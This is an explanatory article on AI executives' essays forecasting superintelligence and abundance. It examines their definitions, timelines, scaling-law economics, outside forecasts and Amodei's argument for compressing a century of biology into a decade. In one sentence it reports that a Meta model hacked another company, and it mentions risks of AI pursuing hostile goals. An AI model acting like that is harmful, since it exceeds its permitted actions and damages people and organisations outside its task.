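# AI company leaders' essays on imminent superintelligence and abundance

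## The essays, their authors and the terms they use

Since September 2024 the heads of several frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models, have published essays predicting that machines far more capable than people will exist within years, and that great prosperity can follow. Sam Altman heads OpenAI, Dario Amodei heads Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg heads Meta, and Mustafa Suleyman leads Microsoft's AI division. Most of their writing uses the terms artificial general intelligence (AGI) and superintelligence. AGI is, roughly, AI that can do most intellectual work at about human level. Superintelligence is AI far more capable than the best humans in nearly every field. They hope for abundance, meaning that intelligence, energy and the goods made with them become so cheap that nearly everyone can have them.

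### The essays in order of date

Altman set out much of the argument in *Moore's Law for Everything*, which he posted in March 2021, before OpenAI's chatbot ChatGPT existed. The title refers to the rule of thumb that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. He expected AI to take over more and more paid work, which would lower the price of labour, and so of most goods, and move wealth from workers to the owners of companies and land. He proposed taxing those owners through an "American Equity Fund". Each year it would collect 2.5% of the market value of large companies, in shares, and 2.5% of the value of privately held land, in dollars, and distribute the proceeds among all adult citizens. He estimated that each might receive about $13,500 a year after a decade. The Algorithmic Bridge, a newsletter on AI, later described the essay simply as a forecast of wealth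 and abundance. That description omits the tax proposal, which is the essay's most useful part because Altman's later posts are less definite about who would pay whom.

The current run of essays began on 23 September 2024 with *The Intelligence Age*, in which Altman (2024) argued that deep learning (the training of large neural networks on data) works and gets predictably better with scale, so superintelligence may be only "a few thousand days" away. He was referring to the scaling laws, measured regularities by which AI models improve as computing power, data and model size grow. If society makes computing power cheap and spreads the benefits, he expected shared prosperity and feats that would have looked like magic to our grandparents. He wrote the post for the general public, in little more than a thousand words. VentureBeat picked out the promises of a repaired climate, a space colony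 and the discovery of all physics. Morris (2024) covered the post for Fortune the next day in *Sam Altman says AI superintelligence could be just 'a few thousand days'*, and Axios' *Altman's hazy AI utopia* (2024) called it a manifesto.

A few weeks later, in October 2024, Amodei published *Machines of Loving Grace*. The essay sets aside when very capable AI will arrive and asks what it could do in the following five to ten years for health, mental health, poor countries, peace and government, and the meaning of work. His central guess is that it would compress the next 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine into five to ten, which he calls the "compressed 21st century". EDRM's *Dario Amodei's Essay on AI, 'Machines of Loving Grace'*, an admiring review on a legal-technology site, gives the length as 14,000 words over 28 pages. It also says that Amodei has a doctorate in biophysics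 and was vice president of research at OpenAI before he left and co-founded Anthropic in 2021. Of the essay's subjects, biology is the one he knows first-hand. He wrote partly to answer people who took him for a pessimist, and he offered the essay as a starting point for a group of experts who could write a better one.

Altman (2025) posted *Reflections* in early January 2025, soon after the second anniversary of ChatGPT's launch. Most of it is memoir, including an account of the day OpenAI's board fired him. His forecast comes near the end, where he writes that OpenAI is "confident we know how to build AGI" and is turning to superintelligence.

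*Three Observations* followed on 9 February 2025. In it, Altman makes three claims about the economics of AI: a model's intelligence grows with the logarithm of the resources spent on it, the cost of a given level of AI falls about tenfold a year, and the value of extra intelligence rises faster than exponentially. He sees no reason for investment to stop growing, and concludes that anyone in 2035 should be able to command as much intellectual capacity as everyone had in 2025. In *Observations About Sam Altman's Observations*, the technology writer M.G. Siegler found the post hard to parse and was not sure whom it was for. He thought it read like an official OpenAI statement, though it appeared on Altman's personal blog.

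In *The Gentle Singularity*, published on 10 June 2025, Altman announced that "the takeoff has started" and that people living through it would find it manageable, as one wonder after another became routine. He expected intelligence and energy to become "wildly abundant" in the 2030s, provided that developers first solve alignment, the problem of making an AI system reliably pursue what its developers or society intend, and then spread access widely. Of the essays covered here, this one has the best evidence of readership. *What the heck is wrong with our AI overlords?* (2026), a hostile Ars Technica article, puts the number of readers at nearly 600,000. Altman's post also displays 7,445 responses, but these are all upvotes, which measure little besides approval.

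Zuckerberg published *Personal Superintelligence*, an essay of about 600 words, on Meta's website on 30 July 2025. He wrote that superintelligence was "now in sight" and that everyone should have a personal one to help with goals of their own choosing. He said unnamed rivals instead want a central system to automate all valuable work and leave humanity living on a dole.

On 23 September 2025, exactly a year after *The Intelligence Age*, Altman posted *Abundant Intelligence*, the shortest of his essays at about 300 words. He suggested that with ten gigawatts of computing power, AI might work out how to cure cancer or how to tutor every student on earth, and that a world short of computing power would have to choose between them. He therefore wanted a factory that could produce a gigawatt of new AI infrastructure every week. He promised news of partners and financing within months, so he was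 presumably writing partly for investors.

Suleyman's *Towards Humanist Superintelligence* (2025), an essay of about 2,500 words dated 6 November 2025, is unlike the others. Suleyman writes that nobody he has met has a reassuring answer to how to control a system that keeps getting smarter than its makers. He says Microsoft will therefore build "humanist" superintelligence, by which he means systems that mostly stick to one domain, have limited autonomy and stay subordinate to people. The essay ends by inviting readers to apply for jobs. Suleyman made the same case in *Toward Humanist Superintelligence* (2025) on Project Syndicate, which distributes commentary to newspapers around the world.

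Amodei's sequel, *The Adolescence of Technology*, appeared on 26 January 2026. It considers the same technology as his 2024 essay and covers five classes of risk, from AI systems with hostile goals of their own to mass unemployment. He thinks humanity's odds are good if it acts carefully, and he wants to "jolt people awake", American policymakers above all. Some of the risks he discusses are existential, meaning they could lead to human extinction or the permanent loss of humanity's potential. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), which drew on an advance copy, gave the sequel's length as 38 pages and already called the 2024 essay "famous".

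Zuckerberg's second essay, Meta's *The Future is for Everyone* (10 August 2026), is the most recent of the group. He argues that the great danger is a few people or institutions controlling superintelligence, and that giving it to everyone would let people check one another. PPC Land, a trade publication for advertisers, counted 6,542 words and noted that Meta had issued the text in eight languages. Days after one of Meta's models had hacked another company, Chan and Ortutay (2026) reported on the essay for the Associated Press in *Mark Zuckerberg writes 6,500-word essay calling concentration the biggest AI risk*.

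Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, has made a similar forecast, mostly in interviews. His phrase for it is "radical abundance".

### What Amodei means by powerful AI

Amodei dislikes the term AGI and uses "powerful AI" instead. He defines it in the 2024 essay and repeats the definition word for word in 2026. He expects something like today's large language models, the systems behind chatbots, though perhaps with a different design, and Amodei gives it six properties:

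1. In pure intelligence it is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields, including biology, programming, mathematics, engineering and writing. It can prove unsolved theorems, write extremely good novels and produce difficult software from scratch.
2. It has every interface that a person working remotely has: text, audio, video, mouse, keyboard and the internet. It can order materials, direct experiments, and give instructions to people or take them, all with more skill than the most capable humans.
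3. It can take on a task that lasts hours, days or weeks and carry it out by itself, asking for clarification where a smart employee would.
4. It has no body, but it can control existing tools, robots and laboratory equipment through a computer. In theory it could design new ones for its own use.
5. The computers that trained it can run millions of copies of it, each working at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed, except where the physical world or other software holds it up. Amodei expected computing clusters to be big enough for this by about 2027.
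6. The copies can work on unrelated tasks or collaborate as people do, perhaps with some groups of them specially trained for particular jobs.

He sums this up as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". The idea depends on numbers and speed as much as on intelligence. A million copies running at 10 to 100 times human speed would do the thinking of 10 to 100 million people, if the work divides neatly among them. Amodei uses the figures loosely, as an illustration, and they don't support much calculation. In the 2026 essay he imagines the country with 50 million inhabitants, then says that AI systems can operate "hundreds of times faster" than humans, and in the same sentence gives the country only ten cognitive actions for each of ours.

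### How the predictions differ

Altman sets a much lower bar for AGI. In *Three Observations* he calls it "a weakly defined term" and uses it to mean a system that can tackle increasingly complex problems, at human level, in many fields. He adds in a footnote that his use of the term does not change the definitions that govern OpenAI's relationship with Microsoft. As Siegler noticed, *The Intelligence Age* never mentions AGI, only superintelligence, which Altman does not define.

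Suleyman defines AGI more strictly, as AI that matches human performance at all tasks, and superintelligence as AI that far exceeds it. But he wants to build something narrower. His leading example is "medical superintelligence", and his evidence is a Microsoft system that correctly diagnosed 85% of a set of very hard published cases. He says human doctors manage about 20% at best on those cases. Zuckerberg sets no threshold. He describes a product, an agent that knows its user well and works for them around the clock.

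Because of these differences, the same system could fulfill one author's forecast and not another's. A program that diagnosed patients better than every doctor but could do nothing else would prove Suleyman right but cover only one of the many fields in Amodei's definition. A model that did the work of a competent junior employee in dozens of occupations would fit Altman's description of AGI but fail the first of Amodei's six properties. So it makes little sense to look for a single arrival date, or to credit one author with another's successful forecast. Amodei's definition is the only one detailed enough to check item by item, but he does not say how anyone would establish that a machine is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner.

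The essays also differ on timing. Altman's "a few thousand days" from September 2024 falls between early 2030 and late 2032, if "a few" means two or three. Amodei wrote in 2024 that powerful AI could come as early as 2026, and in January 2026 that it could be one to two years away, adding each time that it might take much longer. In August 2026 Zuckerberg expected people to be using superintelligence "in the next few years". Suleyman gives the same timeframe, but only for medical superintelligence, and says it is time to stop "endlessly debating capabilities or timing".

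The authors use "alignment" in different senses. In *The Gentle Singularity*, Altman wants AI systems to act towards what people "collectively really want over the long-term". Zuckerberg denies that any such collective target exists, because people's values conflict. He uses alignment to mean that an agent shares "a person's goals and values, not our company's", as quoted by PPC Land. Suleyman treats alignment as getting the machine to care about people, and he puts containment, which means securing and controlling the machine, ahead of it.

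### The chain of claims

The pivotal-century thesis, which is older than most of these essays, shares their expectations about AI but focuses on humanity's long-run future. It holds that this century, mainly because of AI, will shape that future more than almost any other.

The argument for abundance is more specific and has four steps. First, very capable AI arrives soon. Second, it speeds up science, which Altman calls "the biggest driver of overall progress". Third, faster science and cheap machine labour lower the cost of intelligence and energy, and with them the price of most goods. Fourth, the gains reach nearly everyone. Each step depends on the ones before it, so a reader who gave every step an 80% chance, assuming the earlier ones had come true, would give the whole argument about 40%. The authors emphasize different steps. Amodei's longest and most technical passages are about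 science. Zuckerberg is mainly concerned with wide access and treats prosperity as its result. Altman is more guarded about the last step than his reputation suggests. In *Three Observations* he grants that greater equality "does not seem technologically determined", that the balance of power between capital and labour "could easily get messed up", and that fixing it may require early intervention.

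## Why the authors expect superintelligence within years

### The dates and their hedges

Altman's best-known forecast is weaker than the headlines about it, since he committed himself to little more than the view that superintelligence could exist by the early 2030s. In *The Intelligence Age* he called superintelligence in a few thousand days "possible" and added that "it may take longer, but I'm confident we'll get there." Morris quoted both hedges and remarked that "thousands" is "pretty open-ended". Counting from 23 September 2024, 2,000 days end in March 2030, 3,000 in December 2032 and 5,000 in June 2038, and a later arrival would still fit what Altman wrote.

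Altman's later posts suggest that superintelligence is closer but don't give a date. In *Reflections*, he expected everyone to see what OpenAI sees "in the next few years". In *The Gentle Singularity*, he wrote that humanity is "close to building digital superintelligence" and that "the least-likely part of the work is behind us", meaning the scientific insights behind earlier models.

Amodei hedges in much the same way. In 2024 he gave 2026 as the earliest date for powerful AI. In *The Adolescence of Technology* he put it one to two years away or "considerably further out", with "a decent chance" of the short timeline and "a very strong chance" that it comes in the next few years. One to two years from 26 January 2026 means January 2027 to January 2028. Amodei presents this as a repeat of his 2024 view. The predicted wait is about as long as before, but his earliest date became about a year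 later in the fifteen months between the essays. This doesn't refute him, because an earliest date is not a central estimate, but a forecast that stays the same distance away deserves some suspicion.

Neither man gives a probability for his forecast, but the two of them make most of the case for short timelines. They cite the scaling laws, a long and smooth record of improvement, and the help that AI now provides in building better AI.

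### Scaling laws and the cost of each step

A language model learns by predicting the next word in a text, and researchers measure its errors with a number called the loss. The talk slides *Intuitions on Language Models* (Wei, 2024) cite the standard result, which Jared Kaplan and colleagues published in 2020, that loss falls smoothly as the model, its training data and the computing power used to train it all grow. Wei's chart shows no levelling off. A company can use this result to estimate what a bigger model will achieve before paying for it.

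However, loss measures error in predicting words, not intelligence, so nobody can work out from a known improvement in loss when a model will be able to run a biology laboratory. Amodei goes much further than the 2020 paper, claiming that more computing power and training bring predictable gains in "essentially every cognitive skill we are able to measure".

Altman also goes beyond loss. His first observation is that a model's intelligence "roughly equals the log of the resources used to train and run it". He names no base for the logarithm. With base 10, and leaving out constants, intelligence *I* and resources *R* are related by

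*I* = log₁₀ *R*, or equally *R* = 10^*I*.

Each added point of intelligence therefore multiplies the cost by ten. If today's model cost $100 million, a model one point higher would cost $1 billion, and the next three points would raise the cost to $10 billion, $100 billion and $1 trillion. Using another base for the logarithm would change only the size of a point. In base 2, each point is smaller and doubles the cost.

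Steady progress on these terms requires spending to grow exponentially. A company that multiplies its budget by ten every two years gains one point in that time. A company that adds $1 billion each year, going from $1 billion to $4 billion, gains 0.30 points in the first year, then 0.18, then 0.12. Falling prices, the subject of Altman's second observation, make a given level of AI cheaper over time, but at any one moment each further point still takes ten times the spending.

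The case for further investment depends on Altman's third observation, that the "socioeconomic value of linearly increasing intelligence is super-exponential". Without it, the formula would be a good argument for stopping. Suppose that each point of intelligence multiplies a model's value by some factor *g*. Because each point also multiplies the cost by 10, the value per dollar is multiplied by *g*/10. It falls with each step if *g* is below 10, stays constant if *g* is 10, and rises if *g* is above 10. "Super-exponential" means that *g* itself keeps growing. The table starts with an imaginary model that cost $100 million and is worth $500 million.

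| Cost of the model | Value if *g* is always 5 | Value if *g* is always 10 | Value if *g* is 5, then 10, 20 and 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 million | $500 million | $500 million | $500 million |
| $1 billion | $2.5 billion | $5 billion | $2.5 billion |
| $10 billion | $12.5 billion | $50 billion | $25 billion |
| $100 billion | $62.5 billion | $500 billion | $500 billion |
| $1 trillion | $312.5 billion | $5 trillion | $20 trillion |

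If *g* is 5, value grows exponentially but investors still lose money. Moving from the $10 billion model to the $100 billion one costs an extra $90 billion and brings in only an extra $50 billion. Altman therefore needs each tenfold increase in spending to produce at least a tenfold increase in value, which would be a remarkable claim in most industries.

He supports the first observation with the scaling laws and the second with a comparison of the prices of two OpenAI models, but he gives no data for the third before drawing his conclusion about investment. His closest support is the example of a software agent that works like a junior engineer, which a company could copy a thousand or a million times. This suggests how value might jump, because a model that does nine-tenths of a job still needs a person to finish it and a slightly better model doesn't. But a jump at one threshold doesn't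 show that value accelerates at every step.

Value can also grow super-exponentially only over a limited range, unless the economy itself grows enormously. One more step in the last column, with *g* at 80, would produce a model worth $1,600 trillion. That is about 27 years of all labour in the economy, which Amodei values at $60 trillion a year in a footnote to his 2026 essay. The developer would also receive only part of a model's value to society. Amodei imagines a company that supplies AI labour at a fifth of the human price and has a quarter of the market. It would earn $3 trillion a year, or 5% of the value of all labour. A developer that kept 5% of the value in the middle column, where *g* is always 10, would get back 25 cents for every dollar it spent at each step.

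Revenue has at least grown quickly. Todd (2026) reports in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* that OpenAI and Anthropic together were earning at a rate of $100 billion a year by July 2026. Superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments, had expected $90 billion by that December. This is evidence that better models are worth much more. It can't confirm the third observation, because spending also rose, and fast revenue growth would fit the losing column of the table as well as the winning ones.

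### The smooth trend and the "wall"

Amodei relies more on AI's past progress than on a formula. In early 2026 he wrote that three years earlier, AI had struggled with primary-school arithmetic and could barely write a line of code. Now it was starting to make progress on unsolved mathematical problems, and some of the strongest engineers he had met were handing over almost all their coding to it. If the exponential continues, he argued, it "cannot possibly be more than a few years" before AI is better than people at essentially everything. He conceded that this trend is "not certain" to continue but thought a ten-year track record supports the expectation that it will.

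An exponential trend gives a date only if we know what level it has to reach. One measure that Amodei cites allows a rough calculation. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, estimates the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that a model can complete at a given success rate. Amodei gives about four hours at 50% reliability for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. Getting from four hours to a working month of 160 hours takes a little over five doublings, and getting to a working year of 2,000 hours takes about nine. If the figure doubles every four months, models would reach month-long tasks in 21 months and year-long tasks in three years. If it doubles every eight months, they would take three and a half and six years. A forecast of "a few years" is therefore consistent with quite different assumptions, but "one to two years" requires both fast doubling and a lower threshold,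 such as month-long tasks. Because the measure uses 50% reliability, a model that reached that threshold would still fail half the time and would not yet be a reliable employee.

People have declared the trend over before. *Is AI progress slowing down?* describes one such episode in late 2024, when The Information, Reuters and Bloomberg reported in quick succession that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had run into trouble with their next models. Ilya Sutskever, until then perhaps the most prominent believer in scaling, said that the 2010s had been the age of scaling and that "now we're back in the age of wonder and discovery".

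Amodei discounts swings in public opinion about AI. Every few months, he writes, the public decides either that AI is "hitting a wall" or that some breakthrough will change everything, while the models improve at a steady pace. The record since 2024 mostly supports him. Todd reports that the best score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, rose from 40% at the end of 2025 to 94% by September 2026. That same month, OpenAI published an AI-produced solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the Millennium Prize problems, which are among the most famous in mathematics.

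But the progress came from more than the kind of scaling that Kaplan and colleagues measured. Todd names four sources: initial training on text, reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), extra computing power while the model works on an answer, and software that lets a model act as an agent. The authors' descriptions of scaling have widened accordingly. The 2020 result concerned model size, data and training compute. Altman's list in 2025 included the compute used to run a model, and Amodei in 2026 wrote of adding "compute and training tasks". The smooth line therefore partly reflects researchers finding new methods when old ones yielded smaller gains. They may well continue to do so, but no scaling law guarantees it.

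*Former OpenAI Researcher Pushes AGI Back to 2034* (Voss, 2026) cites a March 2025 survey of 475 AI researchers, 76% of whom thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. They pointed to diminishing returns from hardware and a shortage of good training data. Someone could agree with them about the approaches of early 2025 and still expect AGI soon from later ones. This may explain how confident extrapolation can coexist with widespread doubt among researchers.

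Obsolete's *Is Deep Learning Actually Hitting a Wall?* raised a separate worry, that AGI "will just be really expensive", in which case companies could not run it in the huge numbers that make it so powerful in theory. The models it discusses are long out of date, but the point applies directly to Amodei's "country of geniuses", which needs millions of copies. If a single genius cost as much to run as a research institute, it would change rather little, even though it would be impressive.

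The objection that seems hardest to answer is that benchmark trends give little information about an ability powerful AI would need, which is judging which research question is worth a year's work. Amodei's claim covers the skills that researchers "are able to measure", and this judgement is difficult to score. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organisation RAND, notes that leading benchmarks often reach their ceiling within two years and that test questions have leaked into the training data of many models. Evaluators then replace the benchmark with a harder one, but the new one must also test something they can score.

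### AI that speeds up AI research

Both men expect the trend to steepen because AI now helps to build its successors. In *The Gentle Singularity*, Altman called this "a larval version of recursive self-improvement" and imagined researchers doing a decade's work in a year, or in a month. His evidence was thin, based on what he had heard from scientists who thought AI made them two or three times more productive. Amodei had stronger evidence in January 2026, when AI was writing much of Anthropic's code. He thought the company might be one to two years away from models that build the next generation on their own.

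Much better evidence appeared on 5 November 2026 in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the main figures. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. The central measurement, from an index that combines many benchmarks, was 1.9 times, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. When models from all developers were included, the figure was 1.4 times. METR guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the current speed-up.

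This supports Amodei's claim that the feedback loop has started, but the evidence has two major limitations. METR's estimate covers well-specified tasks, the kind AI does best. Anthropic also used its right to redact the report and removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, so outsiders have to trust much of the report without being able to check it.

In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) put the speed-up due to AI at 1.7 times, which credits AI with 80% of the gain from 1.0 to 1.9. They belong to the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group known for *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid progress. Even the most aggressive version of their model had given less than a 4% chance of such a large effect by November 2026. They add that making overall progress 1.7 times faster is a much bigger achievement than making employees 1.7 times more productive.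 Research also depends on computing power and on experiments that take time, so more productive staff don't speed up every part of it equally.

How much this shortens the timeline depends on whether the acceleration compounds. If progress stays at twice the old pace, ten years' worth takes five years. If the pace is double in the first year, fourfold in the second and eightfold in the third, the same progress takes two and a half years. Cotra (2026) writes in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and did not see the unredacted version.

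The word "naive" matters because one measured speed-up over one year cannot establish that the next will be larger. In his 2024 essay, Amodei rejected the idea that intelligence would build on itself and transform the world in seconds or days, because building hardware and running experiments take time. His 2026 argument requires only a milder feedback loop that keeps an already fast trend going or speeds it up slightly.

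### Forecasts from people with less at stake

Altman and Amodei sell the technology whose arrival they predict, so forecasts from people who don't are a useful comparison. The largest sample comes from AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports on a standing panel of AI scientists, economists, policy researchers, industry leaders and superforecasters. *Situational awareness a two year scorecard*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives February 2026 figures from Metaculus, a website that pools predictions. The post's median for the AI Impacts survey differs from the one RAND gives, so its numbers call for some caution. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports the results of the group's 2025 survey.

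| Who answered | When | What they forecast | Median year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,778 AI researchers (AI Impacts) | October 2023 | Machines that outperform people at every task | 2047 |
| Experts on the Forecasting Research Institute panel | April–May 2026 | AGI, assuming it arrives before 2100 | 2050 |
| Superforecasters on the same panel | April–May 2026 | AGI, assuming it arrives before 2100 | 2047 |
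| About 2,000 Metaculus forecasters | February 2026 | AGI | 2033 |
| Participants in the AI Futures Project survey | 2025 | AI better than people at every cognitive task | 2030 |

The panel defines AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of a human. This standard is broad, but well short of outdoing Nobel Prize winners. The median expert gave AGI an 80% chance of arriving by 2100 and, if it does arrive, a 25% chance of arriving by 2039. Multiplying the two gives a roughly 20% chance by 2039, a year after Altman's 5,000 days end. Amodei's dates are earlier still. The AGI forecast comes without a sample size, but 264 experts and superforecasters answered another of the panel's questions in both 2025 and 2026.

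Differences in wording account for some of the spread. Sarma and colleagues point out that the researchers who forecast machines better at every task by 2047 forecast the full automation of labour by 2116, and that rephrasing a question can move the answer by ten to fifteen years. The panel also had the slightly odd task of predicting when most of its own members would agree that AGI exists. But RAND's reviewers found that plenty of disagreement remains when definitions and information are the same. People with similar training in the same organisation often reach very different conclusions from the same data.

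Outside forecasters are more independent than company leaders, but they have underestimated recent progress. Todd compared forecasts with eighteen months of results and found that superforecasters had underestimated progress most and that AI experts had also been too slow. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic: what they expected in six months tended to happen in six to eighteen. In a December 2024 survey of over 1,000 AI researchers, the median date for AI solving a mathematical problem of Millennium Prize difficulty was about 2054, which was 28 years too late. Todd's rule would stretch Amodei's forecast of one to two years to between one and six, or January 2027 to January 2032, although nobody has tested the rule over such long periods.

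The 2026 panel seems to have repeated the mistake. When its survey opened in April, the best model could complete one-and-a-half-hour tasks with 80% success. The median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year, but did not expect eight hours until 2030. The forecast has task length doubling a little more than once in eight months, then about once more over up to four years. Before the survey closed, a model reached three hours and six minutes.

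Predicting next year's benchmark scores correctly does not show that someone is right about AGI. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compared people who expected human-level AI by 2030 with people who expected it later. The second group predicted 2025 slightly better, but the difference was not statistically significant. The groups disagreed mostly about what follows from high benchmark scores, and 2025 did little to settle that.

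Some outside forecasts have since moved much closer to Amodei's. *'I was seriously wrong'* (Croxton, 2026) reported on 19 November 2026 that experts thought superintelligent AI might arrive as soon as 2027. In August, Daniel Kokotajlo, the most bullish member of the AI Futures Project team, had given even odds that AI would surpass the best human AI researchers before 2029. By 10 November, all six people who wrote the group's update thought this would probably happen in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down. They have no AI model to sell, but they want a pause in frontier development, and a near date makes that more urgent. Lifland and colleagues name METR's assessment as the biggest single reason for the change, so the outside forecast closest to Amodei's depends heavily on measurements from inside his own company.

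## How powerful AI would compress a century of science into a decade

In *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei assumes that powerful AI will arrive and asks how fast science could then move. He rejects two extreme answers. The first is that self-improving AI would transform the world almost at once. He thinks physical work is too slow for that. The second is that social obstacles and shortages of data already limit progress, so more intelligence would add very little. He credits the economist Tyler Cowen and the writer Matt Yglesias with raising this second view as a serious concern, though he doubts that either fully believes it. He replies that he can think of hundreds of problems on which a large group of very clever people would make much faster progress, especially if they could direct work in the real world as well as analyse it.

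### Marginal returns to intelligence

To work out what lies between the extremes, Amodei borrows an idea from economics. An air force with a hundred pilots and twenty planes gains little from another pilot, because it is short of planes. In the same way, the marginal returns to intelligence are how much more progress a task yields when someone applies more intelligence to it and leaves everything else fixed. He lists five factors that can keep those returns low:

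- The speed of the outside world. Cells and animals grow at their own pace, and many experiments have to follow one another because each builds on the last.
- The need for data. Particle physicists have plenty of theories but too few accelerator results to choose between them. A superintelligent physicist might help mainly by getting a bigger accelerator built sooner.
- Intrinsic complexity. In a chaotic system, small errors grow exponentially. If an error doubles every day, measuring the starting point a thousand times more precisely extends the forecast by only ten days.
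- Constraints from humans. These include laws, habits and governments. Amodei thinks regulation or misplaced fear has held back nuclear power, supersonic flight and even elevators.
- Physical laws. Nothing travels faster than light, and erasing a bit of information takes a minimum amount of energy.

He expects all of these limits except physical laws to loosen with time. Scientists might learn from cell cultures what they now learn from live animals, or persuade some country to run trials with less bureaucracy. Intelligence would therefore achieve little at first and more later, as it "routes around" the obstacles. This is plausible, but it makes the framework hard to refute, since a slow start would fit it as well as a fast one. The framework also contains no numbers; those come from his account of biology.

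*When Scientific Cognition Is No Longer Scarce* (2026) considers the same question from a national laboratory's perspective, assuming that AI does nearly every computer-based scientific task better and more cheaply than people. It predicts shortages of physical access, validation and institutional capacity, which are close to Amodei's factors. It also adds selection, because once hypotheses cost almost nothing, someone has to decide which ones to test in a laboratory.

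### The argument from major discoveries

Amodei argues that powerful AI would be a "virtual biologist" that designs experiments, runs them through robots or human assistants, and invents new methods of measurement. He is responding to the many biologists who doubt that AI can do much for their field because, in their view, it can analyse their data but can't produce more or better data.

He then says that a small number of major discoveries, perhaps one a year, arguably account for more than half of all progress in biology. Most are tools or techniques, and his examples include the gene-editing method CRISPR, mRNA vaccines, cheap genome sequencing, and CAR-T therapy, which reprograms a patient's immune cells to attack cancer. He gives three reasons for thinking that intelligence limits the number of these discoveries. First, a few researchers make most of them, often the same people repeatedly,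 which suggests skill more than luck. Second, many could have been made earlier. Biologists had known of CRISPR in bacteria since the 1980s, for example, but took another 25 years to turn it into an editing tool. Third, the successful projects were often scrappy afterthoughts, so money was not the limit.

He adds that most of these discoveries don't depend on one another, so researchers could pursue many at once. He guesses that hundreds remain to be made and that powerful AI could make them at least ten times as fast. Ten a year for five to ten years makes 50 to 100 major discoveries, which would take 50 to 100 years at the present rate. This is how he arrives at the "compressed 21st century".

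Amodei's evidence has other explanations. Scientists who have made one great discovery attract better students and equipment, which helps them make the next. Hindsight also makes a missed opportunity look obvious, and nobody counts the bacterial oddities from the 1980s that led nowhere. The overall speedup also depends on how much progress comes from major discoveries. If they account for half of it and come ten times as fast, while the other half continues at its old pace, overall progress is 5.5 times as fast, and ten years produce 55 years' worth. Amodei gets the full tenfold gain only by assuming that everything else in biology and medicine "mostly follows from them".

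The recent history of drug development is hard to reconcile with that assumption. Teslo, in *Clinic-in-the-Loop*, describes Eroom's law (Moore's law spelled backwards), the finding that the inflation-adjusted cost of bringing a new drug to market has doubled about every nine years since the 1950s, a roughly two-hundredfold rise. *Levers for Biological Progress* (McCarty 2024), a direct reply to Amodei, reports that over part of the same period the price of sequencing a human genome fell from $100 million in 2001 to $700 in 2021. Researchers thus developed most of the tools on Amodei's list during decades when drug development produced fewer medicines per dollar. The decline might have been worse without those tools, or researchers may have dealt with the easier diseases first, but better tools have not automatically made new drugs cheaper to develop.

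### Why tenfold and not a hundredfold

Amodei is "very skeptical" that AI could deliver a hundred years of progress in one year. Too many things would have to go right the first time, including animal experiments and the design of microscopes and expensive laboratories. Yet he is open to the idea of a thousand years of progress in five to ten years, which is at least as large a speed-up. The two views are consistent because he distinguishes how long each discovery takes from how many can be pursued at once. If a discovery needs ten rounds of experiments and each takes six months, it will take at least five years. But a thousand laboratories could each work on a different discovery during that time.

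He argues that much of the slowness of clinical trials comes from having to test drugs that barely work. The average cancer drug extends life by a few months and has serious side effects, so researchers need a huge study to tell whether it does more good than harm. As a rule of thumb, halving a drug's effect quadruples the number of patients needed. Drugs that work very well can also use an accelerated approval track. Regulators cleared the mRNA vaccines for COVID in nine months, and he thinks two would have been enough. His forecast assumes that a drug takes about a year from start to finish, that many drugs are in trials at once, and that each problem needs only "a few tries."

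### What he expects medicine to achieve

Amodei says that his list of results follows no rigorous method and will almost certainly be wrong in its details. In October 2024, he expected everything on the list to happen within seven to twelve years on an aggressive timeline.

| Area | Prediction | Reason given |
|---|---|---|
| Infectious disease | Reliable prevention and treatment of nearly all natural infections | Advances of the 20th century, mRNA vaccines |
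| Cancer | Deaths and new cases both down by 95% or more | Death rates already falling about 2% a year |
| Genetic disease | Prevention of most cases, and cures for most people who have one | Embryo screening, a safer successor to CRISPR |
| Alzheimer's disease | Prevention, though existing damage may be hard to reverse | Better tools to find the cause |
| Heart disease, diabetes, obesity, autoimmune disease | Much better treatment | Heart disease deaths already down by over 50%, new weight-loss drugs |
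| Lifespan | Doubled, to about 150 years | Life expectancy rose from about 40 to 75 in the 20th century |
| Mental illness | Cure or prevention of most conditions, including depression, schizophrenia, addiction and post-traumatic stress disorder | Four lines of research, described below |

He also expects "biological freedom", in which people control their weight, appearance and reproduction. These advances would not necessarily reach poor countries.

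The cancer forecast is for a larger decline than the trend behind it would produce in a century. A decline of 2% a year lowers the death rate by 64% after 50 years and by 87% after 100. A 95% reduction takes nearly 150 years, so compressing a full century of progress would not be enough unless AI also made the trend steeper. The trend also covers only deaths, not new cases.

The forecast that the human lifespan could double is weaker still. Amodei concedes that the 20th century's gains came mostly from preventing early deaths, especially of children, which raises the average without slowing ageing. He also points to drugs that lengthen the maximum lifespan of rats by 25 to 50%, but adding 50% to 75 years gives only about 113. In a footnote, he admits that it may be impossible to tell within five to ten years whether the human lifespan has doubled.

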